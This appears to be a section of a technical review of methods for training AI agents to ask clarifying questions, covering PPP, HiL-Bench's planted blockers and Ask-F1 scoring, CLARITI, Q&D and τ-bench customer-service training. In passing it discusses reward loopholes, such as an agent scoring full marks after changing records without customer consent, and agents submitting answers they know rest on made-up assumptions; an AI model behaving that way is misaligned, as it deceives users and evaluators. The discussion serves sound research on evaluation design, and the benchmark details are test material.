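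PPP asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of PPP's sessions, and often said the other two agents asked too few. The study didn't include an agent trained on task success alone, so it can't show whether people liked PPP because it avoided burdensome questions or because it asked any questions at all.

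Participants complained that PPP asked too many questions, that some were too general or repeated, and that others ignored the format they had requested. When they couldn't supply a detail, the agent sometimes kept asking for it. In training, each such question should have lowered its reward by 0.1, but only on runs where it succeeded.

PPP also asked people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, although such questions had stayed rare with the simulated user. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference between simulated and real effort. The study may understate the burden on ordinary users, since participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix while they answered.

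*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar gaps when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went badly, and often rated the agent more favorably. If GPT-5-Nano has the same bias, PPP's training penalized the agent too little for questions that real people find tiresome.

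## Rewarding questions that find a planted gap

The PPP reward penalizes the agent for questions that burden the user. Another approach is to plant gaps in each training task and reward the agent for asking about them. Elfeki and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this with HiL-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-5.4 asked too few questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too many irrelevant ones. They call each planted gap a blocker. Because they have a list of every blocker, a program can score a question as soon as the agent asks it, without waiting to see whether the task succeeds.

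### Tasks with three to five blockers

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and half database tasks from BIRD. In a database task, the agent receives a request in ordinary language and writes a query that returns the answer. It can inspect the database's structure, run queries and search a collection of notes on business terms. Human annotators chose tasks that top models could solve about 85% of the time within three attempts, then edited the instructions, code, data or notes to create 1,131 blockers.

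| Kind of blocker | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | "Countries in the Middle East" can mean different lists of countries |
| Contradictory information | 22% | A request about northern California schools names southern ones |

The answer to a blocker must be hard to guess and must not appear anywhere the agent can look. An exact color code qualifies, but a limit of three retries doesn't, because an experienced developer would try that number anyway. One answer also must not reveal another, so each blocker needs its own question.

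Each task then goes through two automated checks. The reference models must pass the task no more than 5% of the time without the ask tool, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. These checks show that a task's blockers together cause the failures, but not that each blocker matters, since one essential detail out of four would be enough to make every attempt fail. To check each blocker, the benchmark relies on human reviewers, who examined each task five or six times.

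Agents discover most blockers only after they start working. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request and the ask tool. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. In *SWE-Clar*, agents did best when they asked all their questions before coding, but an agent that did this on the database tasks would miss most of the information it needed.

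### A judge with two kinds of reply

The ask_human tool sends each question to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that the researchers keep unchanged so that scores stay comparable. The model compares the question with a description of each blocker and several sample phrasings. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

The judge rejects questions that are too broad to isolate one gap. If a question covers two blockers, the agent gets the answer to only one of them. In a comparison with human labels, 97% of the questions the judge accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. After a rejection, the agent can rephrase and try again, but training still penalizes the rejected attempt.

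A real user could answer many questions that aren't on the list. For example, the maintainers of the billing program could tell the agent whether to mention the time-zone repair in the release notes, but HiL-Bench would count that question as wasted unless an annotator had planted a blocker about release notes. The fixed replies make the test repeatable, but they also narrow what counts as a useful question.

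### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two measures and their harmonic mean:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent asks six questions. Three of the questions each resolve a different blocker, and the other three resolve none. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and Ask-F1 is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

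Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

When every relevant question resolves a new blocker, the formula simplifies to

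Ask-F1 = 2 × hits / (questions + blockers)

An agent gets partial credit on this measure for resolving three of four blockers, though it should still fail the task.

### Scores in spring 2026

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the details and then with the ask tool. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for some of these results.)

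| Tasks and model | Full details | Ask tool | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Coding: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
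| Coding: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Coding: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Coding: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

The losses are so large partly because the agent needs every answer. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 36%, close to the 39.3% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved.

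GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, so it could hardly have resolved more than a quarter of the blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task but only 2.7 per coding task. All four models did worse on coding, which Elfeki and colleagues attribute to the models' knowledge of general engineering practice. A model may fill a gap with the usual solution and not notice that the project requires something else.

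The researchers also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models' failures mostly came from acting confidently on false assumptions. In one task, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to stand for "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the notes, the database had no such column.

The paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved differently, recognizing that it was stuck but submitting an answer anyway. This happened in 9 of the 20 database failures (45%) in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up. But 20 is a small sample, and these failures come from runs without the ask tool, when Claude had nobody to ask. In runs with the tool, it happened in 8 of 20. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that Claude detects gaps but doesn't act on them.

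### Newer models and stronger instructions

A revised version of Elfeki and colleagues' paper adds GPT-5.5. With the ask tool, the model solved 29% of all tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 53%. It was the first model in the paper to resolve more than half of the coding blockers.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In early December 2026, the top entries on the leaderboard that Elfeki and colleagues maintain were Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These figures appear to be the share of all tasks solved within three attempts with the ask tool. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 79.9% across the paper's two kinds of task when given every detail from the start.

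Not all of the rise comes from better models, since some of the same models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 35.3% and 20%, while the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex barely differ. The leaderboard gives no reason. Even so, Muse Wonder solves about twice as many tasks there as Opus 4.6. The leaderboard seems to cover all 300 tasks, of which 200 are public, so some developers may also have trained on the public ones.

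Newer models aren't automatically better at asking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5 at 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7 at 41.7%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly six points, so these declines may not be real.

Instructions can make a large difference without training. The original tests used SWE-agent, a research program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial products instead. With default settings, agents in Claude Code and Codex rarely asked questions, in some cases because the product discouraged them once the agent had finished planning. The researchers then added their own ask tool and detailed instructions on when to use it.

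With these changes, Codex running GPT-5.5 went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, and from asking 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. Claude Code running Opus 4.7 went from solving 3% of tasks to 15%. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Such a rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer to a blocker, but on ordinary projects it would make the agent ask many questions it could answer by reading a file.

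### Paying for each blocker

Elfeki and colleagues also used the benchmark to train a model. They didn't use Ask-F1 as the reward, because a single score at the end of a rollout gives the model little guidance about individual questions. Their reward has two parts:

- Each question that targets an unresolved blocker earns +0.3. A question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker costs 0.1.
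- At the end, the agent earns the share of blockers it has found.

In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss costs 0.1. If p is the chance that a question hits, asking is worthwhile when

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

which gives p > 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. The threshold is about 14% with three blockers and 17% with five. An agent right at the 15% threshold would ask about 26 questions to find all four blockers.

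The paper adds a condition that the final reward is zero if the agent has found no blockers. This changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case, though the paper describes the condition as a guard against an agent that never asks. The agent has a reason to ask only because it is rewarded for questions that find a blocker. A model whose questions almost never found one would get more reward by not asking, and training could teach it to stop asking altogether.

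This reward does not depend on solving the task. An agent that finds four blockers without a miss earns the maximum of 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, even if it submits a broken query. This makes the reward useful for a weak model, because a rollout that finds two blockers scores higher than one that finds none, even when every rollout fails the task.

The paper doesn't name the training algorithm, and it sums the rewards for individual questions into one total per rollout. If training uses only that total, as basic GRPO does, a wasted question in a good rollout gets as much credit as a useful one.

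### When the reward and the metric disagree

The reward is meant to stand in for Ask-F1, but the two can rank the same pair of rollouts differently. Consider a task with four blockers:

| Rollout | Reward | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hits, five misses | 1.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.7 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Two hits, no misses | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The training reward is higher for the agent that found everything with nine questions, while Ask-F1 is higher for the one that stopped after two. The reward for the agent with four hits would fall to 1.1 only after 11 misses, and to the level of an agent that never asked only after 22.

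The disagreement follows from the simplified formula for Ask-F1. One more question raises the expected score only if its chance of a hit is greater than half the current Ask-F1. An agent with two hits and no misses has an Ask-F1 of 0.67, so its next question needs more than a 33% chance of a hit. The training reward requires only 15%. If the agent estimates a 25% chance, asking raises its expected reward but lowers its expected Ask-F1.

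The reward is stricter than the metric until Ask-F1 reaches about 0.31, and more permissive above that. For example, for a model with an Ask-F1 of 0.18, a question with a 12% chance of a hit would improve the metric but lower the expected reward.

In the example, the reward's ranking is arguably the better one. The agent with two hits lacks two essential details and will almost certainly fail, while the other agent can still succeed despite asking five wasted questions. Whether that many wasted questions is acceptable depends on the user. Unlike the effort levels in PPP, a flat penalty of 0.1 doesn't reflect how much work a question causes.

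### Results for the 32-billion-parameter model

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and tested on 30 other tasks of each kind. The table shows each version's results on the kind of task it was trained on.

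| Tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Both precision and recall improved. According to a company blog post, *HiL-Bench* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), the share of tasks solved rose in step with Ask-F1.

The evidence that training improved asking is much stronger than the evidence that it improved task results. The 30 database tasks contain about 120 blockers, so a rise in Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% is very unlikely to be chance. The number of database tasks solved rose from about three to about seven. If training had no effect, a difference that large between two sets of 30 tasks would still occur about three times in ten. On coding, the agent solved about two more tasks, which could easily be chance. The success rates don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks,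 so they may be averages over repeated tests. Repeating the tests would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't make the 30 tasks more representative.

The trained model's Ask-F1 on database tasks was about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Gemini solved 35% of the tasks and the trained model solved 24%. The smaller model may also have had trouble writing correct queries, though with only 30 tasks the gap could be chance. The paper doesn't report how many tasks Qwen3 32B solves when given full details, which would show how much better questions could still help.

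It also doesn't compare this reward with an outcome reward, or with stronger instructions to the untrained model. The second omission matters more because Trinh and colleagues found that new instructions and an added tool brought a gain of 46 points in Codex. The same changes might do little for Qwen3 32B, since GPT-5.5 is far stronger and may follow instructions better. Without the comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement required training.

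### A general skill or a habit of asking

Each version of the model also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on. The paper's chart appears to show that training on coding tasks alone raised Ask-F1 on database tasks from 18% to 30%, and training on database tasks alone raised Ask-F1 on coding tasks from 4% to 12%. Each gain is a little under half of the gain from training on the same kind of task.

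Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect and act on uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than habits specific to one domain. The transfer suggests that the model didn't merely memorize which database terms tend to be vague. The rise in precision suggests that it didn't simply ask more, since indiscriminate questions would have lowered precision. The reward also teaches some restraint within a task, because it subtracts 0.1 for a question about something the agent could have looked up.

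But the same judge answers the questions in both domains, and it accepts narrow questions about one detail and rejects broad ones. A model that learned to ask narrow questions would improve its precision in both domains without getting any better at knowing when it needs help.

Every task in both HiL-Bench domains also has three to five blockers, so an agent that has found two can count on at least one more, and an agent that has found five can stop. A model could learn to expect about four blockers per task. That expectation would transfer from one domain to the other but would be wrong for a request that is already complete.

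The researchers could test this with the existing versions of the HiL-Bench tasks that supply all the answers. If the trained model asked few questions on those versions, that would be good evidence that it can recognize when something is missing. If it still asked about four, it would have learned to ask whether or not anything is missing. The test would have to count questions directly, because Ask-F1 depends on recall, which is undefined when there are no blockers to find.

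Training could also include complete tasks. The reward already handles them, since each question would incur a 0.1 penalty and silence would incur none. But the present penalty may be too small. Suppose 40% of the model's questions hit on tasks with blockers, and it asks just as often on complete ones. In an even mixture, its hit rate falls to 20%. That is still above the 15% threshold, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart would still gain by asking on all of them. With a penalty of 0.2 per miss, the threshold rises to about 27%, and the model would have to learn to distinguish them before asking increased its reward.

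## Training a separate model to ask the questions

In the PPP and HiL-Bench experiments, one model both asks the questions and does the task. Other researchers use a small model, the questioner, to write the questions and a second model to do the task with the answers. They train only the questioner.

Training the questioner separately takes less compute because a program can score its questions without running the task. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a questioner called CLARITI on 1,000 bug reports, using GRPO with groups of eight. An outcome reward would have required 8,000 coding runs of up to 30 steps each for one pass through the reports. Instead, a language model graded the questions against the complete bug report, so no coding agent had to run during training.

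This works only if the grades predict which questions will help the coding agent, so the researchers measured which missing details hurt the agent's performance most and which questions a user could answer.

### Six kinds of missing detail

Human annotators had earlier marked 112 issues from SWE-Bench as badly underspecified and explained what was missing. Vijayvargiya and a co-author sorted these explanations into six categories, and a check of 50 more issues revealed no new categories.

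GPT-5 then wrote three vague versions of each of the 500 SWE-Bench Verified issues, hiding different categories each time. The researchers ran a coding agent on 700 of these versions without letting it ask questions. The agent used Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the base model for PPP. It solved 23.7% of the vague versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers trained three simple statistical models to predict success from a list of the categories present. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, over every order in which the categories could be added. A category's importance is the average size of its Shapley value, ignoring the sign. Error information had the highest importance, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098.

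| Category | Missing from vague issues | Share of total importance | Weight in appendix | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% | 0.340 | 1.00 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 37% | 0.184 | 0.60 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 3% | 0.163 | 0.59 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 12% | 0.143 | 0.42 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
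| Expected behavior | 33% | 0.105 | 0.58 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 15% | 0.065 | 0.23 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The percentages for missing details follow the paper's table. The paper's text swaps two of them, giving 65% for expected behavior and 33% for error information. The researchers argue that training needs weights to correct the balance because the category most often missing is not the most important one. But according to the table, error information is both the most often missing and the most important, which weakens that argument.

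The ranking is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order a trend rather than an established ranking. Because importance ignores the sign of an effect, a category would also look important if its presence made success less likely. Importance also depends on how often a category is present. In a simple linear model with independent categories, it equals 2p(1 − p) times the size of the category's effect, where p is the share of versions that include the category. An effect of 0.4 gives an importance of 0.2 if half the versions include the category, but only 0.07 if 90% do.

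The statistical models may also predict success less well than the paper suggests. Their accuracy was above 80%, which the paper compares with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if only 23.7% of the runs succeeded, always guessing failure would be right 76.3% of the time.

### A reward in four stages

The researchers started from Qwen3 8B and trained it to imitate 3,000 examples. The resulting model often asked about details that were already in the issue, and it reused stock questions. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward with four parts:

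- Non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions / all questions). A redundant question asks for something the vague issue already contains.
- Diversity = 1 − (similar questions / all questions). A question counts as similar if it resembles another in the same set or one written for a different issue.
- Answerability = answerable questions / all questions. A question is answerable if the complete issue contains the answer.
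- Relevance = the average weight of the categories the questions ask about.

The reward is the average of the four scores. The grader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, assigns them in this order. If a set scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity, every later score is zero.

The order of the checks blocks easy ways to earn reward. Redundant questions are always answerable, because the complete issue repeats what the vague one contains, so the grader removes them before it measures answerability. A stock question such as "Which version are you using?" may ask for missing information and be easy to answer, so the model could earn reward by asking it every time. The diversity check comes next to prevent this. In training, the model learned first to avoid redundant questions, then similar ones, and improved more slowly on answerability and relevance.

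The researchers compared answerable and unanswerable questions written by GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The answerable ones more often asked for something the user could copy or observe, such as an error trace or a Python version. A typical unanswerable question asked about the order in which internal components run. As in *Ambig-SWE*, the complete issue represents what the user knows.

The reward doesn't measure whether the questions cover everything the agent needs. Suppose the complete invoice report includes a sample invoice with the wrong date and says that dates should use the customer's time zone. The questioner considers asking for a sample invoice (error information), which time zone to use (expected behavior), and which function formats the date (implementation details, which the report doesn't contain). With the appendix weights, the rewards are:

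| Questions asked | Answerability | Relevance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, time zone and function | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Sample and time zone | 1 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Time zone only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Sample only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The set of questions that leaves out the time zone, the one detail the agent needs, gets the highest reward. Every part of the reward is an average over the questions asked, so the questioner isn't penalized for failing to ask about a missing detail. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, the agent got more reward for each blocker it found.

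The example uses the appendix weights because the relevance scores in the paper fit them and not the shares of importance. The reward follows the Shapley analysis only loosely, since expected behavior has 58% as much weight as error information but had only 31% as much measured importance.

### Results on 250 issues

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 vague issues. GPT-5 played the user, and the same coding agent received the answers before it started work. The table also shows CLARITI before reinforcement learning and two versions trained without one part of the reward.

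| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| No questions, complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

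With CLARITI's questions, the agent solved 92 issues, compared with 56 without any questions. This recovered three quarters of the loss caused by the missing details. With GPT-5's questions it solved 89, but a difference of three issues could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. However, GPT-5 was told to ask "a limited number" of questions, but not how many. A fairer test would also have limited GPT-5 to its three best questions.

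Most of CLARITI's questions were still unanswerable. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, of which 37% were answerable, so the agent received about 1.1 useful answers per issue, compared with about 1.9 from GPT-5's longer lists. On one issue about the plotting library Matplotlib, CLARITI asked nothing, while both GPT models asked only redundant or unanswerable questions.

Training without the answerability score removed nearly all of the gain. The agent solved 24.4% of the issues, only five more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. Other rows in the table don't fit that explanation. GPT-5 asked about 3.2 unanswerable questions per issue, twice as many as this version of CLARITI, yet the agent did much better with GPT-5's questions. The version trained without the relevance score got about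 as many useful answers per issue as the version trained without answerability (0.86 and 0.85), but the agent solved 32.0% of the issues with its questions. The answers may have differed in content, or one of the training runs may have gone unusually badly.

Training without the relevance score lowered the number of solved issues from 92 to 80. This suggests the weights helped, but chance could explain a difference of that size. The paper doesn't test the reward without non-redundancy or diversity. The 24.2% reported for imitation alone can't come from one run on 250 issues, since 60 solved issues would be 24.0% and 61 would be 24.4%.

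### Questions before a long research run

A separate questioner saves even more when the task is long. Deep research agents can spend half an hour browsing the web before they write a report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter questioner to find out what the user wants before such an agent starts. The simulated user has a list of hidden preferences, and the questioner earns more reward the closer its question is in meaning to a preference it should uncover at that point. It also gets a bonus for asking one thing at a time and penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions.

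The questioner improved the reports of all four commercial research agents tested. On DeepResearch Bench, the overall score rose from 39.4 to 45.3 for Google's agent and from 36.6 to 44.9 for OpenAI's. Part of this gain may arise because Luo and colleagues derived some of the simulated user's hidden preferences from the criteria used to grade the reports. The user's answers could therefore reveal those criteria to the agent. Scores also rose on a benchmark that uses separate profiles of real users, so this overlap can't explain the whole effect.

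The questioner asks a fixed number of questions, so it learns what to ask but not whether to ask. The reports improved as that number rose from three to nine, then got worse at twelve.

### What the split loses

CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding agent starts, so it can't ask about gaps the agent discovers while working. Agents often discovered gaps this way in HiL-Bench. CLARITI also reads only the issue, not the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it struggled when recognizing a gap required a deep understanding of the code, and that GPT-5 was better at this.

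A separate questioner can also work during the task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter questioner that reads the result of each tool call and can then put a question to a simulated customer. Its reward compares how well a language model can predict the customer's true goal before and after the answer:

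R = (1/L) [log P(goal | history, question, answer) − log P(goal | history)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the written goal. If the questioner asks nothing, the reward is zero. A reward of 0.15, about the average after 200 training steps, means that the typical probability of each token in the goal rose by 16%. Calculating the reward takes one question and one answer, so the agent doesn't have to finish the task.

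Deng and colleagues tested the questioner with five agents on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained 8-billion-parameter questioner lowered average success to 23.0%. The trained questioner helped all five agents, but the gains were small. Success rose by 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks and by 5.4 points on 50 airline tasks, which is fewer than three airline tasks per agent. Like expected information gain, the reward can also be high for a question whose answer doesn't change what the agent should do.

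Another limitation is that CLARITI's weights come from runs with a single coding agent, although the LHAW results showed that which details matter depends on the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that how much agents gain from having their questions answered varies substantially with the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and runs its commands. The estimated gain in success was also 17.4 percentage points larger when a goal was missing than when it was ambiguous.

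An unchanged agent also can't learn to use the answers better. *CLEAT* avoids this by training the agent to do the task and to estimate what a question is worth at the same time. The two affect each other, because training can improve the agent's use of answers more than its unaided work, or the reverse. A question that was worthless early in training may become useful later.

### Learning from what each question leads to

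Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, train a questioner by comparing what happens after different questions. Their method, Q&D (questioner and drafter), needs no reward model or language-model judge. The questioner puts its questions to a collection of documents, never to the user, so Q&D doesn't train an ask action. But like an agent that asks the user, the questioner has to choose useful questions and decide when to stop.

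The training tasks are questions that take several lookups, such as when "Meet Me in the birthplace of Gracie's director" takes place. The agent has to find the director of the film *Gracie*, then the director's birthplace, St. Louis, and then when *Meet Me in St. Louis* is set. At each step, the questioner asks a question or stops. After each question, a search program returns passages, and a second model, the drafter, updates a draft answer. The drafter never changes during training, so differences in results come from the questions.

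To create training examples, Levy and colleagues return to one step of a recorded run, sample eight alternative questions and continue the run to the end after each. They prefer the question whose run answered the task. If two questions tie, they prefer the one that led to all the required evidence sooner, and then the one that led to more evidence per turn. Only 6% of the comparisons depended on the final answer. Finishing the run for every question is practical because these tasks take only a few searches. The method also needs tasks whose required evidence is known in advance.

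An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model first learns to imitate good decisions. It then trains on pairs of questions using direct preference optimization, a method that makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one. A final stage adds pairs that train the model to ask rather than stop while evidence is missing.

The researchers compared the trained questioner with the same model before training, allowing both the same number of questions. On MuSiQue, the set with the longest chains of lookups, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, up from 78.3% before training. The gains on the other two sets were 7.0 and 5.0 points. The trained model also beat a model 15 times larger on two of the three sets. The additional evidence didn't measurably improve the final answers.

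Deciding when to stop was harder to learn. The table shows how different training signals affected the questioner on 132 MuSiQue tasks. The gain is in percentage points of evidence found, relative to the untrained model.

| Training signal | Gain | Stops when evidence is complete | Asks when evidence is missing | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.3% | 96.4% | 6.29 |
| Imitation | +4.9 | 95.1% | 86.8% | 3.05 |
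| Better questions over worse ones | +16.7 | 98.7% | 86.0% | 2.47 |
| Asking over stopping | −0.5 | 10.1% | 99.6% | 6.95 |
| Both kinds of pair | +15.7 | 42.7% | 94.2% | 4.23 |

Training on pairs of questions taught the model what to ask but also made it stop too early. It had an 86.0% chance of continuing at each unfinished step, so if the steps are independent, it would get through four of them without stopping only 55% of the time. Adding the pairs that favor asking raised the chance per step to 94.2%, or 79% over four steps under the same assumption, but the model then stopped at fewer than half of the points where it already had everything it needed.

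The training data may explain part of this. The final stage had about 20,000 pairs in which asking was better than stopping, but the researchers left out 4,876 pairs from points where the evidence was complete. The model was therefore trained on many examples of stopping too early and apparently none of asking for too long. The result shows only that these signals were poor for learning when to stop, and stopping may not always be harder to learn.

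Levy and colleagues also tested the trained questioner, without further training, in a customer-service agent on 25 retail and 17 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one retail task, a customer wants a different size of boots in a pending order and gives a name and ZIP code, but doesn't know the order number or remember the email address. With the untrained questioner, the agent kept asking for those two missing details and never changed the order. The trained questioner used the name and ZIP code to find the account, then the order and the right boots.

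In retail, success rose from 13% to 34% with one prompt and from 12% to 32% with another. The trained questioner did better on ten of the 25 tasks and worse on none. Airline success rose by 6.9 and 6.4 points. In retail, the trained questioner also beat the larger model by 17.0 and 12.7 points and needed 1.6 to 1.8 fewer follow-up messages from the customer. Training didn't measurably reduce the model's own number of follow-up messages, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure. The agent gained by finding facts in the store's records, so the test provides no evidence that it learned which questions only the customer could answer.

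## Customer-service agents and customers who leave things out

A customer-service agent routinely has to ask questions because only the customer knows what the request is, whereas a coding agent can finish a task without contacting the user. Experiments in customer service show how well agents learn to ask and what happens when the answers are incomplete.

Much of this work builds on the environment introduced in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In its retail half, the agent serves an online store with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. It has tools that look up or change records in the store's database, and a written policy to follow. A language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. At each step, the agent either calls a tool or writes to the customer. It has no separate ask tool, so any message can be an ask action.

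*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps revised versions of the retail and airline settings and adds technical support for phones. In phone support the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, while the retail customer has none and can't do any of the agent's work.

In *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents*, Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues (2024) derived ToolWOZ from an older collection of conversations. ToolWOZ covers restaurants, hotels, trains and tourist attractions. The agent has seven search and booking tools, and each task lists the tool calls the agent should make. Each correct call earns an equal share of the reward, and full success requires all of them.

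### One return request

In one τ-bench task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. A successful conversation could go like this:

1. The customer asks for the return and the exchange together.
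2. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer, so it asks for an email address, or a name and ZIP code. It uses the answer to find the account and the order.
3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent works out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and asks which one the customer wants.
4. The customer chooses the return. The agent asks where to send the refund.
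5. The agent lists the details, asks for a yes, and calls the tool that records the return.

The questions in steps 2 to 4 are information questions, and the one in step 5 is a permission request.

A program then compares the final database with the one the correct return would produce. It also checks that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This works only if each task has a single correct result, so Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that turned out to be ambiguous.

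The reward does not depend on how the agent reached the result. An agent that asks six questions earns as much as one that asks three, provided it stays within its limit of 30 actions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can record the return without the customer's agreement and still score 1. Some training setups add checks. In *SENTINEL* (2026), for example, an agent loses 0.5 if it changes the database without first identifying the customer, which the policy requires.

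### Training with a simulated customer

Lattimer and colleagues had an agent try several alternative replies at each conversation turn and keep the ones that led to a correct tool call. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the kept replies over the discarded ones. The model's rate of full success on ToolWOZ rose from 34% to 59%, compared with 45% after training with PPO on the same tasks.

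In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with an outcome reward and had GPT-4o play the customer in every rollout. They dropped τ-bench's check on the agent's messages because they found it made it harder for the model to learn the right tool calls. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models as a baseline for a new method, using a similar outcome reward and a DeepSeek model as the customer. Both groups first trained their models to imitate example conversations. The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench tasks completed. The 14B results after reinforcement learning are averages of three training runs.

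| Model and domain | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MUA-RL*, 32B, retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 67.3 |
| *MUA-RL*, 32B, airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
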